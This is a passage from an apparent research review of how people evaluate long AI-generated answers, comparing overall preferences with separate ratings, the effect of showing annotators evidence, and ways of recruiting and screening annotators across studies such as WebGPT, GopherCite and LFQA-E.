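The same openness is the main objection to asking for an overall preference, because some of the qualities people want in an answer conflict. An answer that covers every cause of something will be longer than one that explains the main cause well, and an annotator who has to pick one winner must decide how much brevity to give up for completeness. Unless the instructions specify how to make this tradeoff, each annotator will use their own judgment.

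Xu and colleagues give the example of a question about why people go bald on the top of the head but not the sides. The model's answer mentioned a hormone and environmental factors such as sun exposure. The human answer explained one theory in more depth, in which growth of the skull and muscles tightens a band of tissue across the scalp. The expert preferred the model's answer because it gave more than one cause, but noted that both answers left out genetics. Another expert could reasonably have preferred the human answer because it explained one mechanism more fully.

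Xu and colleagues read 50 written justifications from their own experts and 50 from WebGPT's contractors to see which qualities decided people's choices. Ease of understanding most often decided the choice in both groups. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the contractors' choices, while the contractors more often based their choice on concision or specific detail. The two groups judged different questions and answers, so some of the difference may come from the material. Xu and colleagues still conclude that researchers should ask separately about accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding instead of asking for one poorly defined overall judgment.

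Jahan and colleagues approached the same problem statistically, by inferring from people's choices how much each quality mattered to them. They used automatic tools to score both answers in 5,074 pairs on a range of qualities, then fitted a model that predicted the preferred answer from the differences in scores. Coherence and completeness had the most influence on the prediction, while factuality had only a moderate influence, similar to that of concision and the use of examples. If people do weigh answers this way, their priorities are very different from the order Nakano and colleagues gave their contractors. But the weights depend on how well the tools measured each quality, and factual accuracy is much harder to score automatically than coherence, so its true influence may well be greater.

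Separate ratings have problems too. One is the halo effect, in which a rater who likes an answer overall scores it higher on every criterion. When the same person rates coherence, accuracy and completeness in turn, the three ratings may partly repeat a single impression. A list of criteria can also leave out qualities that experienced people recognise in good work but find hard to put into words.

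In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. For each task, they varied a language model's instructions to produce work at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored documents against a detailed list of criteria written for each task, with points for good features and deductions for faults such as invented material. They also chose between documents in pairs.

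Yang and colleagues needed the three levels because each method is itself a definition of quality, so neither can be used to check the other. They knew the intended order of the versions and could see how well each method recovered it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the rankings from paired choices averaged 0.908 and those from the separate criteria averaged 0.150. The paired choices also took less than half the time.

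The size of that difference depends on combining many judgments. Individual paired choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and individual scores 54.2%. The test also assumes that the intended order was the true one. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, but if the better versions were also longer, a general preference for length would have helped the paired choices match that order. Still, the result seriously challenges the assumption that breaking quality into parts must make a judgment more reliable.

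### Overall preference against separate ratings of research reports

In the most detailed test on long answers, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI examined whether human preferences could validate an automatic judge, a language model that scores computer science research reports on four measures. Answer recall is the share of necessary points that a report covers, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Citation recall is the share of claims that the cited sources fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. The judge's overall score is the average of the four.

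In the main round of annotation, five experts ranked reports for 200 questions, with two experts assigned to each question. For each question they read three reports from a pool of six systems and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed.

A ranking of three reports contains three comparisons. If report A gets gold, B silver and C bronze, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. If A gets gold and the other two tie for silver, A beats both and the third comparison is a tie. The 200 questions therefore gave 600 pairs. Ranking is efficient because an expert reads only three reports to produce three comparisons, whereas judging three pairs separately would take six readings. However, the three comparisons are not independent evidence, because the third follows from the other two.

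Hwang and colleagues then compared the experts with the automatic judge at two levels. At the system level, they averaged all the results for each system and asked whether experts and judge put the systems in the same order. At the instance level, they asked whether the two agreed about the particular reports in front of them. The final rankings of the six systems were these:

| System | Rank from experts | Rank from automatic judge |
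|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA with a smaller model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Hwang and colleagues used tau-b, a version that also allows for ties. Six systems make 15 pairs, and the two rankings in the table agree on 11 and disagree on 4, so tau is (11 − 4) / 15, or 0.47. Hwang and colleagues report a slightly lower system-level figure of 0.40, probably because they averaged the results for two halves of the question set.

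At the instance level, the correlation was only 0.25. Agreement is usually higher at the system level because scores are averaged over many reports. Each system wrote about 100 of the reports, so if an expert disliked one for a reason unrelated to the system's general quality, that judgment would have little effect on the system's average.

Averaging does not remove disagreements that consistently go in the same direction. Three of the four conflicting pairs in the table involve Elicit, which the experts consistently ranked lower than the judge did. Hwang and colleagues suspect that they caused some of this by converting every report to a common format, which changed how Elicit's reports were meant to look. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the comparisons where both experts agreed. None of these figures is precise, because a single reversed pair moves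 tau by 0.13 with six systems and by 0.20 with five.

The experts' overall preferences matched the judge's overall score more often than its individual measures. In the main round, the experts' choice agreed with the judge's overall score in 51.6% of pairs, with its answer recall in 47.3%, and with its answer relevance in 34.5%. The experts agreed with each other in 55.0% of pairs, under a strict rule for ties. The low agreement with the individual measures may mean that the judge was bad at measuring relevance, or that the experts were choosing on other grounds.

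To separate the two, Hwang and colleagues ran smaller rounds in which experts also rated each quality directly. The experts ticked every irrelevant passage, answered on a five-point scale whether the report covered everything they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. Only then did they rank the three reports. In the first of these rounds, four experts each judged five questions close to their own field, which gave 60 pairs. The automatic judge agreed with them as follows:

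| Automatic measure | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with a direct rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Overall score | 65.0% | 66.7% |

The judge's scores for answer recall did not correlate with the experts' preferences (tau was 0.00), but they correlated reasonably well with the experts' ratings of recall (0.49). On questions the experts had written themselves, agreement was similarly higher with recall ratings than with preferences, at 60.0% compared with 25.3%. The experts evidently did not choose reports mainly for their coverage, so their preferences could not show whether the judge measured coverage well.

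The size of the improvement is less certain. Recall matched overall preference 47.3% of the time in the main round, which had ten times as many pairs, so 25.0% may be an unusually low starting point. Experts in the smaller rounds also ranked the reports after spending a long time on relevance, coverage and citations, which may have brought their preferences closer to the judge's overall score. Agreement between the two was higher than in the main round, but the questions and the experts' familiarity with them had also changed.

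Citation precision was the exception because the experts had chosen which claims to check, and often chose different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues gave 15 researchers 80 claims that the judge had already assessed. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported and 75% on whether a citation supported its claim. These percentages count single claims and citations rather than pairs of reports, so they are not directly comparable with the table. But they suggest that people and the judge may disagree about the same quality if they assess different parts of a report.

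The direct ratings also showed how each expert had reached an overall choice. One expert's rankings most closely followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. This is good evidence for Xu and colleagues' objection, because the experts rated the same qualities under the same instructions and still combined them differently.

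### Matching the wording to the purpose

Hwang and colleagues nevertheless defend using overall preference to rank systems. They argue that annotators find it easier than scoring, that it can reveal fine differences a fixed scale would miss, and that it ranked the systems reasonably in their own data. In the main round, the judge's overall score also matched the experts' preferences better than any single measure did, which suggests that the experts were responding to several qualities at once. A developer choosing which of two systems to release needs some way to combine those qualities, and many overall choices provide one without anyone having to specify the weights.

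An overall choice is less useful the more the annotators' priorities differ from those of the eventual readers. If annotators care about brevity and readers care about completeness, collecting more judgments will make the ranking more precise but won't correct it. An order of priority like WebGPT's can reduce the problem when the designers know what readers need, but it moves the decision from the annotators to the designers, who may be wrong.

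To check an automatic measure of one quality, Hwang and colleagues recommend asking people about that quality directly, with instructions that mirror those given to the automatic judge. Asking about specific qualities also helps a developer decide what to fix, because an overall loss to another system doesn't show whether the answers were incomplete or badly organised. The *Hurdles* results show that a system can lead on one quality and trail on another.

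To find out whether an answer is good enough to use, an evaluator needs a judgment with a fixed threshold, such as GopherCite's two boxes or WebGPT's rating of "worse than no answer". Such a judgment adds little work to a comparison, because the annotator has already read both answers.

Researchers need to publish the full wording of the task, whichever version they choose. Most of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed name the qualities that annotators judged. But readers can't tell from a name such as "coherence" or "usefulness" which question had priority, or whether ticking an earlier box forced the annotator to choose a particular answer.

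## Deciding what evidence annotators see

GopherCite's raters could judge whether an answer was supported because they had a quotation to read beside it. Other annotators have seen only the answers, or have also had a search engine or a set of references. An evidence document is a source text, or a passage quoted from one, that annotators see alongside an answer. The main reason to supply one is that a false explanation can read just as well as a true one. But evidence takes time to read, and whoever selects it can influence the annotators' judgments.

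An evaluator can also give annotators a trusted answer and have them mark the others against it. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *LFQA-E*, did this to build a dataset for testing automatic judges. With that method included, studies of long answers have used five arrangements:

| What annotators have besides the question and answers | Who selects it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | ELI5's crowdworkers |
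| A search engine | Each annotator | The *Hurdles* volunteers |
| References gathered while researching the answer | The writer of the answer | WebGPT and its demonstrators |
| One passage, quoted word for word | The writer of the answer | GopherCite |
| A trusted reference answer | The evaluators | LFQA-E |

### Nothing, or a search engine

In the original ELI5 study, Fan and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether single answers were correct, without giving them any documents. In one version of the task, workers could reply "I don't know", but they did so only about 8% of the time. ELI5 questions range from why stale biscuits go soft to discrete mathematics, so the workers probably didn't know enough to judge the other 92%. Many probably relied on how convincing an answer sounded.

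Krishna and colleagues allowed the volunteers in the *Hurdles* study to use search engines and suggested that they keep to Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues later wrote, mistakenly, that these volunteers had no access to outside information. Despite having search, the volunteers said afterwards that correctness was hard to assess because they were often unfamiliar with the technical subjects, and that experts would be better judges.

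The annotators were allowed to search, but they may not have searched much. They took about two minutes per pair, and the system's answers alone averaged 187 words, so they had little time to look anything up. When they compared the cautious and freer versions of the system, ties were slightly more common on factual correctness than on the other two questions, as one would expect if facts were the hardest to judge.

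Nakano and colleagues were stricter when their contractors compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's. They required fact-checking and warned that answers might contain subtle errors or fabrications. This should help with annotators who wouldn't otherwise check. But annotators who search separately may disagree about an answer only because they found different sources.

### Checking support instead of truth

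Nakano and colleagues designed WebGPT's references so that annotators wouldn't have to do this research themselves. While the model browses, it can quote an extract from a page, and the browser saves the extract with the page's title and domain name. The model then writes its answer from these extracts, and annotators see the same ones. They count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backs it or it is common knowledge.

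One WebGPT answer about why some words are considered "bad" contains the claim that people often swear when they feel strong emotions, and cites a page from Vermont Public Radio. An annotator would need to know something about the psychology of swearing to judge whether the claim is true, but would only need to find it in the extract from that page to judge whether it is supported.

Nakano and colleagues argue that judging claims against a set of sources is more accurate, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and are much easier to compare with sources than with the world. They also expect the judgments to be less noisy, because an evaluator can write an unambiguous procedure for checking whether the sources support a claim. Annotators should then agree more often, and the project should need fewer judgments to reach the same result. Finally, they argue that references improve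 transparency, since ordinary users can follow them up too.

Menick and colleagues narrowed the evidence to a single quotation. The software restricts GopherCite's quotations to text that occurs in the source, so it cannot invent one. Raters see the quotation and the title of the page. Menick and colleagues argue that raters can check this faster than a link to a whole page, where they would have to find the relevant part themselves.

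Under their definition of "supported", a rater who knows that the answer is false must not tick the box, even if the quotation agrees with it perfectly. An expert may therefore reject an answer and quotation that a novice would accept. WebGPT's allowance for common knowledge can have the opposite effect, because a well-informed annotator may accept a claim that a novice would want a source for.

### Whether WebGPT and GopherCite tested the benefit

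These are good arguments, but in their main experiments, neither team had annotators judge the same answers with and without evidence. Nakano and colleagues state that references improve agreement between annotators. They measured 73% agreement on comparisons where annotators had references, but give no matching figure for comparisons without them. WebGPT's two tests against human answers can't isolate the effect of evidence, because too much else changed between them.

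Menick and colleagues did run a test in which the answers stayed the same and the evidence changed. They took 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a dataset that comes with short correct answers and the Wikipedia paragraphs containing them. They then showed raters the correct answer with different passages from the same article:

| Passage shown with the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
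|---|---|
| The paragraph that the dataset's annotators had chosen | 83.5% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

Raters read the passages and did not just approve answers that they recognised or liked. Evidence also affected which answer they preferred. Raters compared two versions of the same correct answer, one with the best-worded sentence as evidence and the other with the chosen paragraph. The version with the sentence had a win rate of only 34.5%, when it should have been about 50% if evidence had made no difference. The instructions partly guaranteed this result, since they told raters to prefer an answer that was plausible and supported over one that was not.

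But all of these answers were correct, so the test can't show whether evidence helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The answers were also short, often a single name, and checking a name against a paragraph is much easier than checking a long explanation against several sources.

### ELI5's check with the support documents

The ELI5 study comes closer to comparing judgments of long answers with and without evidence. Crowdworkers judged accuracy without documents, and then Fan and colleagues judged a smaller set of 100 answers themselves, using the support documents. The crowdworkers found the system that copied sentences only slightly more accurate than the multi-task system, which wrote its own. Fan and colleagues found 40% of the copied answers accurate, much as the crowdworkers had, but only 19% of the multi-task system's answers fully accurate.

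The documents may have exposed mistakes that the crowdworkers had missed. Fan and colleagues note that the multi-task system could answer a question and still include a false statement, which is easy to overlook in a readable paragraph. But the judges had also changed. The researchers had built the systems and knew how those systems tended to fail, and they may have read more carefully than people paid by the task.

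The choice of document also favoured the copying system. It took its sentences from the support document, so a judge who checked there would always find them. The multi-task system could write something true that the document didn't contain, especially since about a third of the documents lacked a complete answer. A fairer test would have used documents that neither system had seen.

The check is still a useful warning against relying only on crowdworkers. Their judgments made the two systems look about equally accurate, when one may have been right twice as often as the other.

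### A controlled experiment on single claims

The best controlled evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 crowdworkers and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other players, and verifying each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

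One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program could find, and a third saw an explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The three groups judged the claims correctly this often:

| Shown with the claim | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
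|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The paragraphs raised accuracy by 14 points, which is good evidence that source texts help people judge facts. The explanations helped just as much on average and were quicker to use, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw nothing. They often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

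The paragraphs helped least on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, yet evaluators most need annotators to catch the mistakes that models are prone to make. On these claims, the paragraphs raised accuracy only from 49% to 54%, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. These were probably the hardest claims, or the ones for which the search had missed important evidence. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of claims.

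Another group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, with citations linking the two. This setup most closely matches a WebGPT answer with its references. People in this group relied less on wrong explanations than those who saw only the explanation, but were no more accurate than those who saw only the paragraphs. Adding sources to a persuasive text therefore seems to make people less likely to be misled by it.

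This may not apply to long answers, for two reasons. First, the search program picked paragraphs relevant to a claim, whether or not the claim was true, while WebGPT and GopherCite pick the passages that accompany their own answers. Second, the workers had only one claim to check at a time. At two and a half minutes per claim, checking ten claims in each of two answers would take about 50 minutes. Annotators with less time will have to check a selection of claims, and the follow-up by Hwang and colleagues suggests that people who check different claims can reach different verdicts on the same answer.

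### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to attract false answers, to measure how often GopherCite's answers were supported by the quoted evidence but false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

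Raters who saw the answers with quotations judged 59.3% plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters saw the same answers without quotations but with TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4% truthful. More than a third of the answers must therefore have been plausible and supported but not truthful. Gopher, the underlying model, gave no evidence but was truthful more often (31.0%), although fewer of its answers were informative.

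TruthfulQA is an extreme case, and the gap on ordinary questions is surely smaller. The raters' comments suggest that they knew Red Bull doesn't give people wings and were following what they took to be the rules, so better instructions might remove some of these cases. Menick and colleagues identify a harder problem. Few web pages state that an energy drink can't make wings grow, so a model that must quote something can more easily support the false answer than the true one.

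Some true claims can't be supported by a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which a system could properly support only by listing every president's occupations. Other claims depend on several sources together, or need an argument to connect the source with the conclusion, but GopherCite could give only one quotation. If annotators penalise everything without a quotable source, they will favour answers made of facts that someone has already written down in one place. For "why" questions, that may exclude the best part of a good explanation.

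### When the system picks its own evidence

WebGPT and GopherCite both learned from human preferences, so training rewarded them for finding evidence that annotators liked. The WebGPT paper acknowledges that its procedure rewards convincing references even if they are not a fair sample of what is known. The GopherCite paper points out that a quotation from one study can look decisive to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. A rater who follows the instructions has no reason to object, because the quotation is accurate and supports the claim.

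Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. In an example they chose to show a failure, someone asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT replied that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. There is plenty of evidence against this, but an annotator who sees only the model's references would have to search for it. Nakano and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and more disputed questions.

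Annotators can partly guard against unreliable sources by rating each source's trustworthiness, as WebGPT's contractors did. But someone has to decide what makes a source trustworthy, and Nakano and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree with their decisions. GopherCite had no such filter and used whatever Google returned. A list of approved sources wouldn't solve the problem either, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every subject people ask about.

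An answer can contain mistakes even when its sources were chosen honestly. Most of WebGPT's errors came from paraphrasing or combining its sources rather than from wild invention. References should make these mistakes the easiest to catch, because the annotator can see the original wording. Yet Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, because their annotators had trouble spotting subtle inventions.

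References may also affect people who never read them. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from language models that search the web. Answers with more citations were more likely to win (coefficient 0.209, statistically significant), and the models that scored highest also tended to cite more sources. This preference may be partly deserved, since models that took in more search results also cited more, and their answers may have been better researched. But people can easily see how many citations an answer has without checking whether they support the text. In the *OpenScholar* study, for example, most of the papers that GPT-4o cited without search did not exist.

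WebGPT and GopherCite both suggest debate as a remedy, with one model presenting evidence for a claim and another against it. Si and colleagues tested a simple version by showing one group of crowdworkers two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they were no more accurate than the group that saw plain Wikipedia paragraphs.

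Part of the problem was that ChatGPT argued poorly. For example, it tried to refute the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that Neptune has 14, which supports the claim. Stronger models would presumably argue better, which could help annotators find real mistakes but could also make the wrong side harder to reject. For now, the evidence favours showing annotators passages that someone other than the answering system has selected.

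### What the documents leave out

Besides checking the claims an answer makes, an annotator has to notice what it leaves out. A system's references are little help with this, because a system that missed part of the subject probably didn't collect any references about it. In the baldness example, the expert noticed that neither answer mentioned genetics. An annotator with passages about hormones and sun exposure could have confirmed every claim in the first answer without learning that genetics was also a cause.

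Discussing WebGPT's contractors, Xu and colleagues argue that judging completeness takes deeper knowledge of a field than a few retrieved articles can give. One of their examples also shows why people outside a field may misjudge the articles. An expert rejected an answer about blood clots partly because it said blood thinners break clots down, which they can't do. Suppose that answer had come with a hospital web page stating that doctors treat clots with blood thinners. The page would be reliable and relevant, and many people would take it as support for the false claim.

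This argument rests on examples, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether documents would have helped or misled their own experts. It also doesn't show that documents are useless to other annotators, since the workers in the fact-checking experiment had no special knowledge and still gained 14 points. But those workers only had to decide whether a statement was true, not what else it should have included.

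### A reference answer as the key

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues deal with omissions directly by pairing each of 1,618 English and Chinese questions with a reference answer. Teachers and professors wrote the Chinese references, which came with exam questions. The English ones were top-ranked answers from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Two annotators screened each reference, and the team discarded it if either found it invalid, for instance because it was wrong, vague or a joke.

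Other annotators, who had a background in the subject or had taken courses in it, then compared pairs of responses:

1. They read the question and the reference, and listed the pieces of information needed for an answer.
2. They looked for each piece in both responses and marked it as present and accurate, present but inaccurate, or missing.
3. They noted anything that was not in the reference and decided whether it was relevant or just padding. If a sentence mixed correct and incorrect information, they separated the two.
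4. They chose the response that was more informative and complete, or called a tie.

Each comparison took about seven minutes, and two people judged it independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement comes from both annotators working from the same reference. If the reference leaves out something important, both will probably overlook it.

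An open question has many good answers, which made ROUGE a poor measure of long answers and is also a problem when annotators use an answer key. Unlike ROUGE, annotators can recognise the same idea in different words, but they still have to decide how to treat an idea that isn't in the key. One question in the dataset is how humans came to calculate time. The reference answer concentrates on farming, the sun and moon, and the development of calendars. One response explained that Roman hours changed in length with the seasons and that Romans named parts of the day after events such as the cock's crow. It lost to a response that began with the sun, moon and stars. The winner may well have been better, but the Roman details could earn little credit under this method however good they were.

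The reference also can't help annotators catch mistakes about things it doesn't cover. Another question asks how metals and electricity lead to chips and computers, and the reference explains how silicon switches called transistors can carry out logical operations. The response that annotators preferred discussed logic and transistors, but it also wrongly defined a Turing machine as any machine that uses yes-or-no values. A Turing machine is an abstract model of computation, and an annotator would need to know some computer science to catch the mistake. The losing response listed silicon among the metals, which the reference could help annotators catch because it describes silicon as part of a semiconductor.

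The method is therefore strongest where an answer should cover a definite set of points and someone qualified has listed them, as in an exam. It is weaker for the English questions, where the key is one popular forum answer that was screened for being reasonable. Fan, Ling and colleagues argue that evaluation without clear criteria is inherently unreliable, and they criticise Xu and colleagues for having experts compare answers without references. But their main experiments did not have a group of annotators judge the same pairs without the key, so we don't know how much the key improved the judgments.

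### Judging accuracy and judging overall quality

Almost all the good evidence that showing documents helps annotators concerns judgments of factual accuracy. Whether documents also improve judgments of overall quality is a separate question, because people choose between long answers for many reasons that documents can't settle. WebGPT's contractors had references for every answer and were told to give unsupported information the most weight. Yet in the justifications that Xu and colleagues read, the contractors most often chose between answers based on how easy they were to understand.

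The GopherCite team saw something similar in the comparison with Reddit, where raters could read the quotations but were not asked whether they supported the answers. GopherCite's win rate was 42.9%, and Menick and colleagues report that raters often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content. One rater said it was hard to decide which answer was more credible when both seemed to give much the same information in different words. The quotations seem to have had little influence on many of the raters' choices.

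The ELI5 results show why this matters for ranking systems. Without documents, crowdworkers preferred the multi-task system to the copying system in 57% of comparisons. With documents, Fan and colleagues found the copying system accurate about twice as often as the multi-task system, but relevant less often (68% compared with 84%). Seeing the documents would probably have changed some crowdworkers' minds about accuracy. Their preferences might also have changed, depending on how much they cared about accuracy compared with relevance, but Fan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with documents.

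Showing annotators documents could even make their overall preferences less useful. An annotator who spends most of their time checking quotations may give too much weight to whatever was easiest to check. A user who reads the answer without opening its references would choose differently, and the user's choice is the one that matters if the goal is to predict what users will like. For medical or legal questions, where a mistake could do serious harm, it is probably better for annotators to check the facts even if most users wouldn't.

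An evaluator who needs both kinds of judgment could ask for the preference first, then show the documents, ask about accuracy and let annotators revise their choice. Both answers should come with the same documents, chosen by someone who doesn't know which system wrote which answer. This would take longer than a single comparison, but the number of revised choices would show how often the evidence changes people's preferences, which neither WebGPT's nor GopherCite's results can show.

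## Recruiting annotators: crowdworkers, trained contractors and domain experts

Even with good documents, annotators need some knowledge of their own, and how much they have depends on whom the evaluator recruits. Crowdworkers take small paid tasks from an online platform and may never work on the same study twice. Trained contractors stay with one project for longer and learn its procedure. Domain experts already know the subject. Some studies have used unpaid volunteers instead.

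### Volunteers and crowdworkers

Krishna and colleagues paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether two short questions were paraphrases, but recruited 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, to compare long answers. They write that crowdworkers are unlikely to spend time reading and analysing long texts. The crowdworkers had to live in the US, the UK or Australia and have completed at least 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of 95% or more. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of questions, and the researchers still checked the results by hand.

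The volunteers were willing to read, but the questions covered history, politics, biology and many other subjects. A computer science student can tell whether a paragraph on the causes of a war stays on topic and whether it repeats itself, but may not know whether it names the right causes. The volunteers therefore recommended domain experts for judging correctness. They also found the length of the answers tiring, because many pairs took careful thought. Shorter sessions might help with this.

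Crowdworkers have the same gaps in knowledge, and the usual screening doesn't detect them. A high approval rate is a sign that someone follows instructions and finishes the work, but it doesn't measure their knowledge of a subject. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied whether programs that predict which answer people will prefer overvalue features such as length, jargon and flattery. The researchers recruited 300 people for each study through Prolific, a platform for finding paid participants. All were fluent in English, had approval rates of at least 99% and had passed Prolific's own test for work on AI tasks. They chose between two answers, or called a tie, and gave a short reason. The researchers did not use Prolific for the part on vagueness, because the questions often required specialised knowledge.

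### Training and screening contractors

Nakano and colleagues hired 10 freelancers through Upwork, and later 46 more through Surge AI, a company that supplies annotators, to compare WebGPT's answers using the seven-step procedure. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Each candidate did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the work by hand. The contractors learned the task from a video and a detailed instruction document. They were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

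The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor to monitor how often contractors agreed with the researchers and with each other.

Training of this kind can teach annotators to check whether a reference supports a claim and to weigh unsupported claims consistently, but it can't cover every subject that people ask about on Reddit.

The top five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half the data, counting both the comparisons and the answers that contractors wrote as examples for the model. The other 51 supplied about 1% each on average. A large part of the 21,500 comparisons may therefore record the preferences of a handful of people. If one of the five had an unusual dislike of analogies, for example, it could have influenced WebGPT's training more than the opinions of several other contractors combined.

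Those five also had the most practice, which presumably made them faster and more consistent, but practice can also lead people to skip steps. Nakano and colleagues asked about shortcuts when they surveyed contractors who had done at least 32 tasks. Most respondents enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, although a significant minority found it repetitive. Any large project would benefit from limiting each person's share of the comparisons, or at least from reporting whether the results change without the busiest annotators.

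For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues recruited from a crowdsourcing platform but screened people much more strictly than usual. Candidates had to be in the UK, speak English as their first language and have an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 candidates judged 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged. To pass, they had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on which answers were plausible, which were supported and which answer was better, leaving out ties. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, whom the researchers called "super raters".

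Everyone who joined a new experiment, including super raters, also had to pass a simpler check. They had to judge at least three of four easy examples correctly, and they saw the correct answer to each with an explanation. About 85% passed. This check removes people who have misunderstood the task or aren't reading, while the stricter test also removes people who read carefully but disagree with the researchers.

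### Whether screening selects for the researchers' taste

When researchers screen annotators against their own answers, disagreement is good evidence of a mistake on some judgments. For example, a rater who marks a claim as "supported" by a quotation that doesn't mention it is wrong. Overall preference is different because the researchers have no special authority over which of two decent answers is nicer to read. If they prefer short answers, candidates who prefer fuller ones will fail the test, and those who pass will agree that short answers are better. That agreement will look like evidence about people in general, even though the test helped produce it.

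A test of 20 pairs also screens annotators only roughly. If none of the pairs is a tie, an 85% threshold requires 17 matches. Someone who matches the researchers 80% of the time in the long run has about a 41% chance of reaching 17 on any one of the three judgments, while someone who matches them 90% of the time has a 13% chance of falling short. The first 20 pairs were about short factual questions, but the super raters later judged explanations for the training data as well, and agreement about one-line answers may not carry over to paragraphs.

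All of GopherCite's training data came from the super raters. The researchers also used their own judgments to decide when to stop training the model that scored GopherCite's answers, so their preferences could influence the system in two ways.

Menick and colleagues, however, recruited new raters from outside the pool for the final test on ELI5 questions. They screened these raters only with the four easy examples, and collected six ratings of each item instead of three because they expected to discard some. The 42.9% win rate against Reddit answers therefore came from raters who had not been selected for agreeing with the researchers, and who could mark GopherCite down if it had learned narrow preferences. Nakano and colleagues took a similar precaution by hiring new contractors for their own comparison with Reddit.

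WebGPT's regular contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. These similar rates could mean that training and screening had produced contractors who shared the researchers' standards, or that most educated people would have made similar choices anyway. A project could test this by keeping some candidates who pass the attention check but fail the agreement test, and seeing whether they rank the systems differently.

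### Thirteen experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues took the volunteers' advice and hired domain experts. They looked for three in each of seven fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in the field, for example as a teacher. Thirty-five candidates did a paid trial of five questions. Only 13 were both qualified and willing to continue, so three fields had a single expert.

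The annotators this study calls experts had fairly modest qualifications. Most of WebGPT's contractors also had degrees, but they judged questions on every subject, while the experts in this study judged only questions in their own field, such as biology.

The questions came from Reddit posts from July to December 2021, too late to be in the training data of the GPT-3 model that answered them. Each field had 20 questions with one pair of answers each, for 140 pairs in total. In 75 pairs, a popular human answer was paired with one from GPT-3. In the other 65, it was paired with a less popular human answer, to check whether experts and Reddit voters valued the same things. Experts had to choose one answer, say whether the choice was difficult, and explain it in a paragraph. Every expert judged all the pairs in their field, which produced 260 judgments.

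| Field | Experts | Judgments of GPT-3 against a human | Preferred GPT-3 | Preferred the more popular of two human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 30 | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| Physics | 2 | 20 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Economics | 2 | 20 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Computing | 1 | 10 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| History | 3 | 45 | 24.4% | 80.0% |
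| Average of the fields | | | 61.8% | 62.4% |

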